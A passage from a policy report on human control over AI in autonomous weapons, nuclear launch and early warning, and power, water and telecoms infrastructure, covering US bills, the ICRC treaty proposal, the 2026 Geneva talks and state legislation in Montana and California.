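Slotkin's bill would let the defense secretary waive the limits by finding "extraordinary circumstances" affecting national security. A waiver lets the government keep a strict rule for ordinary times and still respond to an emergency, but critics object that the people who want to use a weapon will also decide what counts as an emergency. Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University who studies military technology, told Responsible Statecraft that leaving "appropriate" undefined is a loophole that would probably make Slotkin's bill meaningless. He also doubted Gillibrand's system of senior approval because one of the officials who could give it is Emil Michael, an under secretary who strongly supports military AI.

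Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association disagreed, calling the exceptions in both bills "very strict" because senior officials would have to give a credible explanation. But he conceded that the department will always find a way around Congress if it is determined to. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict would rather have Congress vote before the military uses such a weapon.

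Chappell's alternative would change what happens when Congress does nothing. If the secretary grants a waiver, the weapon can go into use unless Congress passes a law to stop it, which the president could veto. Under Gillibrand's bill, a fully autonomous weapon outside the exceptions stays prohibited until both houses pass a joint resolution to allow it. Because Congress often fails to act, the bill's limit is much stronger, but it might delay a weapon the military urgently needed. As a compromise, waivers could expire after, say, 60 days unless Congress renewed them.

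### The case for speed

Americans for Responsible Innovation favours legal limits but takes the military's arguments seriously. AI can search more surveillance data than any staff could read, and a force that observes and decides faster than its enemy has an advantage. The group considers jamming the best argument for autonomy, but adds that mistakes are most dangerous when the radio link is cut, because nobody can recall the drone.

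In a January 2026 memo, Secretary Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Basumallik and colleagues report.

Missile defence is the clearest case for an exemption. If a ship's crew has 20 seconds to stop an incoming missile, a five-second pause for approval uses a quarter of that time. A salvo makes the problem worse because approvals would queue while the missiles kept coming.

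Gillibrand's bill, Schiff's bill and the House bill all allow for this in different ways. The House bill exempts missile defence systems as a class. Schiff's bill exempts systems used only against incoming munitions, if there is too little time for a person to authorise each shot and death or serious injury is not reasonably foreseeable. Its exemption also lists "unmanned aircraft systems", which exempts drones themselves, though Schiff presumably meant defences against them.

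Schiff's condition about foreseeable deaths is worth keeping. In 2003, Patriot missile defence batteries shot down allied aircraft. An exemption for all missile defence systems would cover a battery with many friendly aircraft overhead, but Schiff's exemption probably would not. Waiting for a person to approve the shot could still be fatal if the object turned out to be a missile, so keeping friendly aircraft out of the zone where the battery fires automatically may be a better safeguard.

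### Would five seconds be enough?

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the minimum if they notified Congress, and the rule wouldn't apply to time-critical defences. The group bases the number on research about how quickly people understand a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and a report on telling friend from foe in combat. Below roughly three seconds, it says, people can't form even a minimal understanding of a situation. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time adds less.

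A driver needs to see where the other cars are, but a soldier deciding whether to kill someone may also have to work out whether the person on the screen is surrendering or whether there are children in the building. Five seconds might be enough to notice that the system has marked an ambulance, but it is very unlikely to be enough to check where the target came from.

The group's own evidence also suggests that five seconds is too short for manual control to make a meaningful difference. In one of the Patriot shootings, of a Tornado jet, the operator had less than ten seconds, and the group concludes that the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless at ten seconds or less. The group does call five seconds a conservative floor and says that operators also need training, clear displays and a command culture in which they are expected to question the machine. The Patriot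 would probably also fall under the exclusion for time-critical defence, so the proposal might not have changed the case that the group uses to justify it.

The volume of targets is another problem. An officer who spent five seconds on each target could approve 1,000 in 83 minutes. This would satisfy the rule, but most of the approvals would be nominal.

The proposal also needs to specify what happens if the officer does nothing, which may well matter more than the exact number of seconds. The group seems to intend for the human to be in the loop, so the weapon would have to hold fire until someone agrees. If it instead fires when the five seconds run out, the human is on the loop, with a short chance to object.

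An inspector can measure a fixed minimum time from a log, which isn't possible with a standard like "appropriate". A minimum would also rule out some designs in which human intervention is physically impossible. Schiff sets no number, and under the HALO Act testers "may" check whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment. Making that check compulsory would let the required time vary with the weapon and the setting.

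### The Senate framework and the final defence bill

These bills had little chance of passing alone, so their sponsors looked to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version for fiscal 2027 by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June 2026, as reported in Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026).

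Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the committee's language on autonomous weapons to a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Other parts came from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly aimed to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). The Republican majority agreed to include the combined text in the draft.

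The committee kept the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the department would have to *ensure* that personnel exercise this judgment. The directive only requires weapons that allow them to. Under the committee's standard, operators must be able to supervise a system and to intervene or terminate its action. Fail-safe mechanisms must let them take manual control, and the system must send them enough data to monitor it. The department must also keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

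Together these come close to a human on the loop, but they do not require a person to approve each target. They also fit some weapons badly, since nobody can take manual control of a drone whose radio link is jammed. A workable fail-safe for such a weapon would have to be on board, such as a timer that ends the mission.

A new repository would collect reports of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than disasters and could show that a system keeps choosing bad targets that operators happen to catch. The Pentagon's operational test office would make sure weapons pass the kind of realistic testing current policy already requires. The administration had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

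The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so the framework is not a limit on autonomy as such. It would write the existing senior review into law but omits the directive's waiver, so Basumallik and colleagues consider it unclear whether the waiver would survive. A department normally can't waive a statute through its own policy, so the omission may mean that the waiver would end, but a clause saying so would prevent a dispute.

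The House committee's much shorter provision gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy, including procedures to identify who is responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" the use of force. That wording describes a revocable authorisation quite well but leaves the details to the Pentagon.

The Senate did not debate its own version in July because a vote to take it up failed on the 14th, with 50 in favour and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its bill on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December.

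The first two titles of that text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), deal with procurement and research. They include standards for autonomous weapons that protect against small drones, and "operational autonomy requirements" for unmanned surface vessels. None of their section headings mentions human judgment. The Senate framework may still be elsewhere in the bill, because a general rule on the use of force could fall under another title, and the House committee had put its own provision in Title XV. On 8 December the negotiated text was still a bill, so the rules in force remained the Pentagon's policy and the reporting duties from earlier defence acts.

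## International rules on autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

Apart from older treaties on mines, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The international limits on them come from the law of armed conflict, the general rules on how armies may fight, which governments wrote with human soldiers in mind. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Mirjana Spoljaric, called for a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). Three months later, governments meeting in Geneva failed to agree to negotiate one. Governments agree more about nuclear weapons, and several nuclear powers have promised that a human will decide on any launch.

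### What the law of armed conflict already requires

The principle of distinction allows armies to attack only combatants and military objectives. It protects civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, and it protects soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The duty of precaution requires commanders to do everything feasible to check their targets and reduce harm to civilians, and to call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military.

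An officer who releases a munition that searches for tanks knows much less about what it will hit, when, and who is likely to be there than an officer who orders an air strike on a particular bridge. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the officer releasing the munition must therefore judge beforehand whether every strike it could make would be lawful, anywhere in its search area and at any time while it is active.

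That judgment gets harder as the search area and time grow. Suppose a munition mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank once, on average, for every 1,000 hours it spends searching one square kilometre. If it searches 10 square kilometres for half an hour, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 0.5 per cent. If it searches 100 square kilometres for ten hours, the chance is about 63 per cent. An officer could reasonably approve the first mission and not the second, even though the software is the same.

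Lawyers disagree about what counts as one attack when a weapon can strike many times. The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins when a human activates the weapon. The answer affects how an army assesses proportionality. If it sends munitions after several radars as part of one assault on an air-defence system, it can weigh the civilian harm from each strike against the military advantage of the whole assault. It cannot do this for a munition left in the air to hit whatever targets appear, because nothing connects the strikes.

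Precaution may also oblige an army to choose a different weapon. The ICRC argues that if an autonomous weapon strikes too fast for anyone to step in, the army may have to use a slower weapon that an operator could stop, provided one is available and would spare civilians. On this reading, an army can't excuse a bad strike by saying that nobody had time to prevent it.

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine, before a new weapon reaches the battlefield, whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. A modified weapon needs a new review if the change affects how it works, so an army that retrained its drones' target recognition every week might have to review them every week. Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish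 the result.

### Whether that law is enough

Russia argues that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms to new prohibitions, according to JURIST. Most governments at the Geneva conference replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting.

The ICRC concedes part of Russia's point, saying that a rigorous legal review should already lead to many of the limits it wants. But it adds that states disagree about what the existing rules require, so one ministry may approve a weapon that another would reject. If the law already implies most of these limits, an army that obeys it would give up little by accepting them in a treaty, though the ICRC admits that parts of its proposal go beyond existing law.

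Another dispute is over who is responsible for a wrongful death. Some lawyers hold that the commander who launches a drone remains responsible for what it does. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) objects that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. If the enemy has jammed the drone's radio link, nobody can establish what its sensors detected, even afterwards, and a commander who did not foresee the killing is unlikely to be prosecuted.

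This objection shows that convictions would be rare, but the attack could still be unlawful. It is also a reason to prefer fixed limits to general principles. To prove that a commander took too few precautions, a prosecutor has to reconstruct what the commander knew, whereas proving a breach of a two-hour limit requires the settings the crew entered before launch. Those settings would still be difficult to obtain from a hostile army.

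### The two-part proposal

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest (Al-Monitor, 2026).

One ban would cover unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC compares using them to firing blind. The other would cover weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) suggests wording that forbids weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. This ban would not cover a munition that recognises tanks, even though it would kill the crew, because the tank triggers it. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines similarly bans mines that a footstep sets off but not anti-vehicle mines.

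For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes limits on:

- the target, which must be military by nature, such as a missile, radar, tank or warship;
- the area, the duration and the number of strikes;
- the surroundings, which must contain no civilians or civilian objects;
- supervision, so that a person can watch the weapon and switch it off in time. Where this isn't feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself.

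The restriction to targets that are military by nature addresses the risk that a target's status will change between launch and strike. A tank is still a military object when the munition finds it three hours later. A bus that carries soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while the enemy uses it that way. By the afternoon it may be carrying families, and a program that identifies targets by shape can't detect the change.

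A ship's defensive gun would comply easily, at least in open water. A tank-hunting munition could comply in an empty desert but not in a town. Much would depend on how strictly governments interpreted the first ban, on unpredictable weapons. The ICRC lists weapons that use machine learning among those likely to be unpredictable. Its argument is strongest for systems that keep learning after launch, because they may no longer behave as they did in tests. A munition with a fixed image classifier doesn't have that problem. Engineers can measure how often it mistakes a lorry for a tank, even if they can't fully explain any single mistake. A treaty that required a full explanation would ban most modern target recognition, so negotiators would need to specify how much explanation is enough.

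By July 2026 a UN group of experts from the negotiating governments had drafted much of this proposal. Their draft prohibited weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit, required human judgment and control, and called for realistic testing. It did not ban targeting people, and it no longer restricted targets to those that are military by nature, as an earlier version had. The ICRC still considered the draft good enough to begin negotiations, but asked the experts to add both limits.

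### Should weapons that target people be banned?

On 3 December 2026, less than two weeks after the Geneva talks ended, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) urged governments to revisit a specific ban on anti-personnel systems. The title states the moral argument. The ICRC's position paper makes the detailed legal case, which is mostly about how quickly a person's status can change.

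A soldier can become a protected person within seconds by dropping a rifle or losing consciousness, whereas a tank can't surrender by itself. To a sensor, a soldier who puts down a weapon and raises both hands may look much like one who is lifting a weapon to fire. States also disagree about which gestures signal surrender. France treats a white flag as surrender, while the United States treats it as a request to talk. Civilian protection can depend on intent. A civilian who steals rifles from an army base to sell them remains protected, but one who steals them for the enemy may be a lawful target during the theft. The ICRC adds that a swarm unable to recognise surrender could leave no survivors, which may violate the old rule against giving no quarter.

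The ICRC also worries that such weapons would spread. Armed groups could copy them, and police forces could adopt them, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort.

Opponents of a ban can argue that the weapons armies would use instead may be less discriminating. An artillery shell kills everyone near where it lands, including people trying to surrender. A drone that fired only when it recognised a rifle, and held fire when in doubt, might kill fewer people who should be spared. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than frightened soldiers do, partly because a machine doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself. Opponents can also point out that the ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage" realistic situations in which these weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations, but does not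 call them unlawful everywhere. In a trench system that civilians left long ago, the remaining difficulty is recognising the wounded and the surrendering. On this view, legal reviews should decide case by case whether a weapon's use is lawful.

This reply is a strong argument against a permanent ban, but it applies less well to the weapons that armies are likely to build soon. It depends on a machine that can recognise surrender, and nobody has shown one that does so reliably in combat. Armies would also have alternatives to artillery under a ban, because an operator could still fly a drone and choose each person it attacks. The ban would restrict armies most where jamming cuts the operator off, but in those conditions nobody could call off an autonomous weapon's mistaken attack. As a compromise with the ban's opponents, a treaty could ban these weapons now and require governments to review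 the evidence after, say, ten years.

The ICRC prefers to act early because of what happened with other weapons. Governments banned blinding lasers in 1995 before any army had fielded them, and the ban has held. They banned anti-personnel mines only after decades of use. Casualties then fell greatly, but several military powers never joined, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty because they fear Russia.

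### The reported killings in Ukraine

It may already be too late to ban autonomous anti-personnel weapons before anyone uses them. According to the ICRC's position paper, autonomous weapons are currently used against objects rather than people, but Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes two reported incidents in Ukraine that cast doubt on this.

Around November 2024, a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets. The crew chose an area, and Kokhanovskyy said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If his account is right, these were probably the first people killed by drones that chose their own targets. But a manufacturer has a commercial reason to make its product sound formidable, and his statement doesn't establish what the software could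 distinguish. It does suggest that nobody expected the drones to spare a soldier who surrendered.

In the second incident, in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, a Russian drone with experimental AI guidance killed three civilians. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. A forensic analysis found that it was flying without a link to an operator and steering itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. The absence of a link and the intended type of target are therefore better established than anything about Bakhmut. The deaths seem to have resulted from a navigation error rather than from the drone mistaking the civilians for its target.

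The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would cover the Bakhmut attack if the drones' target profile included soldiers and not only vehicles. It would not cover the Zaporizhzhia attack, where the drone was searching for fuel tanks. The proposal's restrictions would matter more there, because propane tanks at a petrol station are not military by nature and the drone was flying where civilians were present. A treaty with only the proposal's two bans might have left that attack to existing law, unless the drone's guidance was poor enough to count as unpredictable.

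Activists say that armies have used drones that can strike independently in a few places but have not deployed them widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### How the Geneva conference ended

The treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and already has protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They meet for a review conference about every five years, and the seventh took place in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026.

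Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states supported a one-year deadline instead. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reported that more than 70 states had declared themselves ready to negotiate in August. During the conference, it counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

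Russia and the United States led the resistance. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the changes to the text over the week. It appeared in a newsletter published by Lex International, which wants a treaty, but it is the most detailed account available. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not accepted. On Friday, diplomats discussed a "framework protocol", although few of them seemed to know what that was.

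Supporters of a treaty then made several concessions. The protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still referred to negotiating an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". According to reports, Russia objected to those words and to the word "negotiate", and its delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 a.m., states had removed both phrases and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

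That decision commits the members to very little. The expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft a text and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The members will choose only when the drafting ends. They have not promised to include any prohibition, and any member can block the draft, its legal form or its adoption. Even a binding protocol would apply only to states that joined it.

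Still, the wording has moved forward slowly. In 2021 the same conference asked the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (GGE on LAWS, 2022). In 2023 states asked for "a set of elements of an instrument"; the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* quotes the full request. Now they have asked for the instrument itself. The Swiss foreign ministry called this a significant step forward, which is a fair description of the wording, but the change took five years, and drone software changes much faster.

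Governments that want binding rules sooner could negotiate outside the convention, where one state can't stop them. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, is another possible forum. In November 2025, 156 states supported a resolution there on the dangers of autonomous weapons, according to Asia Times. Fewer might sign a treaty, since voting for a resolution commits a government to almost nothing and only 98 states were open to binding talks a year later.

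A treaty of this kind would probably lack the countries that are developing autonomous weapons fastest. It would not have bound Russia in Zaporizhzhia. It could still restrain the armies that joined, shape what their arms companies build, and give other governments a standard for criticising countries that stayed out. The alternative is to keep negotiating with Russia and the United States and accept whatever text they will allow. Since the 2026 mandate does not guarantee a binding agreement, supporters of a treaty have little to lose by preparing for both options.

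### Nuclear launch

Governments find it easier to promise human control over nuclear weapons than over other weapons, because few leaders want to let a machine decide to launch a nuclear attack and most would gain nothing by it.

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had said so together. The statement is not a treaty, and it doesn't define human control, set up inspections or specify what either country would have to change.

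The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in a 2022 joint paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep humans in control of and involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to at least some of the intelligence and warnings that reach a leader. Russia had made no equivalent public pledge when Biden and Xi met. This matters because Russia inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for passing on a launch order if an attack had killed the country's leaders. In the version that became known after the Cold War, officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision.

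An international commission of experts recommended in September 2025 that states bar AI from ever authorising a nuclear strike. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that the commission's work fed into a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused. The declaration covered military AI in general, so their refusal doesn't show that they want machines to launch nuclear weapons. Their refusal also suggests that even a widely accepted rule has a better chance in a short agreement of its own.

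In 2023, US Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck proposed a bill to deny funding for any autonomous system that launched a nuclear weapon, or selected targets for one, without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee included a ban in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft prohibited using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

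The word "detonation" is a useful addition. A human might approve the launch of a nuclear-armed underwater drone that then waited for days near a coast. If the ban covered only launch decisions, software could still choose when to detonate it.

The 2026 text is narrower than the 2023 bill in that it doesn't mention targets. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting. AI could therefore detect an apparent attack, estimate its size, recommend a response and select the targets, as long as a person made the final decision to launch.

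### Early warning and the false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile. It soon reported four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty in a bunker near Moscow, had to tell the Soviet command within minutes whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, because a real first strike would probably have involved hundreds of missiles, not five, and he didn't fully trust the new system. Ground radars later found no missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

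The Soviet system would have complied with the Senate committee's ban, because no machine was about to launch anything that night. A modern system in which an AI classifier did Petrov's job and sent its conclusion straight to the president would also comply. Petrov had no power to launch, but his judgment determined what the people with that power would hear. A rule that requires human control only over the final decision would allow a government to automate everything that informs it.

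A leader's final approval is a weak safeguard against a false warning. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and after detection and briefing a president might have ten minutes or less to decide. The president can't examine the satellite data in that time, so approval may become a formality.

When real attacks are very unlikely, even an accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system never misses a real attack, raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand, and operates where the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million. Over a million days, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and one true one. If an alarm sounded, a president who was told only that the system was 99.9 per cent accurate might think an attack almost certain, when the odds would be about a thousand to one against it.

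AI may still have a place in early warning. A well-trained system might have recognised the reflections in 1983 and dismissed them faster than Petrov could. But such false alarms often come from conditions that nobody anticipated, where trained systems are least reliable. Governments could use AI as an extra check while requiring that trained officers see the underlying sensor data and can contradict the software. They could also require confirmation from a second type of sensor that feeds a separate system. The United States already uses satellites and radars to confirm each other, but a single AI model that processed data from both could misread both in the same way.

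Rules on targeting could be stricter, because military planners prepare most nuclear target lists in peacetime and have weeks to check each entry. Requiring human approval would therefore not slow them down in a crisis. The exception is mobile missile launchers, carried on lorries or submarines, which planners may want AI to track in real time. A country that thought its launchers were no longer hidden might fire before losing them, even if humans made every launch decision on both sides.

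## Energy, water and telecommunications

A power grid can leave people even less time to act than a nuclear warning does. When a large power station fails, the rest of the grid has only seconds to replace the missing power before automatic switches start cutting customers off. The grid also depends on decisions that operators make hours or days ahead. Water and telephone networks also combine fast and slow decisions, so requiring human approval for every decision would break them, though exempting all the fast ones could exempt too much.

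### Layers of control

The fastest controls on a power grid are its protection systems. If a tree falls on a line, a relay detects the surge of current and opens a circuit breaker, usually within about a tenth of a second.

The next layer keeps supply equal to demand. The grid's frequency, normally 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) in Europe, falls when customers draw more power than generators supply. Generators and batteries measure the frequency themselves and adjust their output within seconds. A central computer then sends new targets to power stations every few seconds to bring the frequency back to normal. Above these automatic layers, control-room operators decide over several minutes which stations to start and which lines to switch. Planners schedule generation and maintenance from a day to many months ahead.

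Water networks are mostly slower, because stored water gives staff time to respond. A town that uses 500 cubic metres an hour can draw on a full tank of 5,000 cubic metres for ten hours, even if every pump stops. Pressure surges are the main exception. If a valve suddenly stops water moving at one metre a second through a long steel pipe, the pressure jumps by roughly 10 bar, which can burst a weak section. No operator could react in time, so engineers limit how fast the valve can close.

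About every millisecond, a mobile phone mast selects which phones may transmit. When a cable breaks, routers can switch to a backup path in about 50 milliseconds. But engineers plan network configuration changes days ahead and usually make them at night.

AI is mainly used for slower tasks today, while fixed automation still does most of the fast work. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, California's main grid operator uses machine learning to forecast demand, solar and wind output, and congestion on its lines. In July 2025, the operator was preparing to manage outages with AI. Phone companies in the state use AI to spot faults and predict outages, and the state water board uses machine learning to analyse its data. People would usually have time to approve what these AI systems propose. This could change as grids add batteries, because a company that owns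 many batteries has a commercial reason to let trained software decide when each one charges.

### Why nobody can approve every action

If a 50 Hz grid carrying 50 GW suddenly loses a 2 GW power station, its frequency falls. Inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to keep spinning, is the first thing to slow the fall. Engineers measure it with an inertia constant, which is the number of seconds the energy stored in the rotation could supply the generators' full rated power. Generators rated at 50 GW in total with a constant of 4 seconds store 200 gigajoules.

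The missing 2 GW drains 2 gigajoules from that store every second, or 1 per cent. Stored energy depends on the square of the speed, so the generators slow by half of 1 per cent each second, and so does the frequency. The standard formula gives the same result:

rate of fall = (50 Hz × 2 GW) ÷ (2 × 4 s × 50 GW) = 0.25 Hz per second

If nothing responds, the frequency drops from 50 Hz to 49 Hz in about four seconds, and an operator could take that long to notice the alarm. At 49 Hz, grids in continental Europe start to disconnect customers automatically. At the same rate, the frequency would reach 47.5 Hz after ten seconds. Around that level, European generators may disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse.

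The margin shrinks as solar panels and batteries replace spinning generators, because they add no inertia unless their electronics imitate it. With an inertia constant of 2 seconds, the same loss would lower the frequency by 1 Hz in two seconds.

Britain had a similar failure on 9 August 2019, when lightning struck a power line and the grid lost about 1.9 GW of generation. Automatic reserves slowed the fall in frequency, but after a little over a minute it reached 48.8 Hz and relays cut off about a million customers. These responses were automated because they had to happen within seconds. Engineers then directed the recovery and reconnected everyone within about 45 minutes.

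Even where a person has time to approve one command, there may be too many commands to approve. If a central computer sends a new target to each of 100 power stations every four seconds, it issues 25 commands a second. At five seconds per approval, the grid would need 125 people approving commands at all times, and they would have little idea what they were approving.

### Where human approval fits

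Under a workable rule, humans would set operating limits for fast functions and approve slow actions that could do serious harm. An operator might allow a battery controller to supply up to 200 MW for 15 minutes whenever the frequency falls below 49.8 Hz, and require it to get permission for anything more. Human approval would suit actions such as opening a dam's gates or changing the chemicals in drinking water. Sharma and Pursiainen take a similar view and would accept more autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time.

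Some actions are both fast and serious, such as cutting off a million customers to save the rest of the grid. Engineers have to decide in advance which districts lose power first, and they use fixed relays whose behaviour they can check beforehand. A legal limit could bar trained models from this function until a utility shows that they are as predictable as the relays.

The limits also have to cap the total power that can be switched at once. A command to one 5 kW home battery has little effect on the grid, but a program that switches 100,000 of them at once shifts supply or demand by 500 MW, as much as the output of a medium-sized power station.

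A simple limit on a setting can stop a dangerous command, whether it comes from a hacker, an employee or an AI system. In 2021, at a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, the setting for lye, a caustic chemical, jumped from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator saw the change and reversed it. Officials first blamed a hacker, but investigators could not confirm this. A controller that rejected any setting above, say, 200 parts per million would have blocked the change, whatever its source.

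Operating limits can be too tight in an emergency. The grid might need 300 MW from a battery whose controller is allowed to supply only 200. An operator who has a minute to act can raise the limit, but if the shortage will cause a blackout in three seconds, the grid has to rely on its other defences. Engineers therefore need to consider rare events when they choose limits.

### Montana's abandoned shutdown duty

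As introduced by state senator Daniel Zolnikov, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required deployers to be able to disable an AI system and return to human control, a duty that was later abandoned. The introduced bill also required deployers to consider the disruption a shutdown might cause, and to review and test a plan every year for running the facility without the AI.

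The yearly test was probably the most valuable part, since staff can lose the skill to run a plant by hand. The phrase "revert to human control" was less well chosen, because it suits a waterworks with ten hours of storage but not grid frequency, which nobody can control by hand. A better rule would let a utility fall back on fixed automation for its fastest functions.

Zolnikov then asked for the amendment that replaced these duties with a written risk policy. The amended *Senate Bill No. 212* passed a Senate committee 13–0, the full Senate 50–0 and the House 61–38, according to LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025).

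The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), as enacted, requires very little of operators. They must write a policy that takes account of a recognised risk framework, but they have no deadline for writing it and don't have to test it or file it with a regulator. A plan they have already prepared under federal requirements is enough. One framework the act names, "ISO/IEC 4200", seems to be a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI.

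The act may also make stronger limits harder to adopt later. Its main purpose is to protect a right to own and use computers. State and local governments may restrict that right only where the restriction is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest, a very difficult standard to meet. Zolnikov's original bill listed the ability to shut down an AI system and return a facility to human control as an example of such an interest. The enacted version lists only the development of a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a city that required a shutdown switch at its privately owned waterworks could still defend the rule in court, but without the original bill's wording to support it.

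According to MultiState, Montana's list of critical facilities includes power plants, water systems and telecommunications networks. But the act exempts "networking" technologies from its definition of critical AI, which removes much of its coverage of telecommunications. An AI system that routes phone and internet traffic would probably be exempt, even though a serious routing mistake is one of the most likely ways for software to bring down a network.

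### California's two bills

SB 833's basic rule requires a human to approve an AI system's actions in advance. An AI system that corrects grid frequency would be useless under that rule, so the exceptions were very important. McNerney changed them during 2025.

An earlier version, which CalMatters reproduces, exempted a system if human oversight would cause "an immediate pause that would destabilize that system". This exemption fits the frequency problem well, but it applied only to existing systems and removed the duty to monitor them as well as the duty to approve their actions. The July 2025 version kept the monitoring duty for every system but waived prior approval wherever that would be "substantially disruptive to the operation of the covered AI system".

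The later exception was much wider because it depended on disruption to the AI rather than to the service. If a state agency used AI to schedule releases from a reservoir, waiting an hour for approval would rarely endanger anyone, but it could easily disrupt software that recalculates its plan every five minutes. A better exception would combine the two versions by waiving approval only where waiting would endanger the service and requiring monitoring in every case.

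SB 833 would have applied only to state agencies. It would have covered the Department of Water Resources, which runs the dams and pumps that carry water from northern to southern California, but not city waterworks or phone companies. The state's main grid operator would probably have been exempt too, since it is a non-profit corporation.

Agencies would also have had to identify their own covered systems, and a related California survey raises doubts about how well they would have done so. When the Department of Technology asked 204 state bodies about high-risk automated decision systems, all 198 that replied reported having none. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found this hard to reconcile with the wide use of AI in state infrastructure. The survey's definition may partly explain the result. It covered decisions about matters such as housing and credit, so an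 agency could honestly leave out software that runs a dam.

The Assembly Committee on Appropriations estimated in August 2025 that the bill might cost state agencies a total of tens of millions of dollars a year. The Office of Emergency Services alone expected to need six new staff and $4.6 million in the first year. The state fire department already had people overseeing its AI tools, so it would have paid mainly for assessments and reports. The committee's members held back the bill in August 2026. Cost probably counted against it, since weighing costs is the committee's main job.

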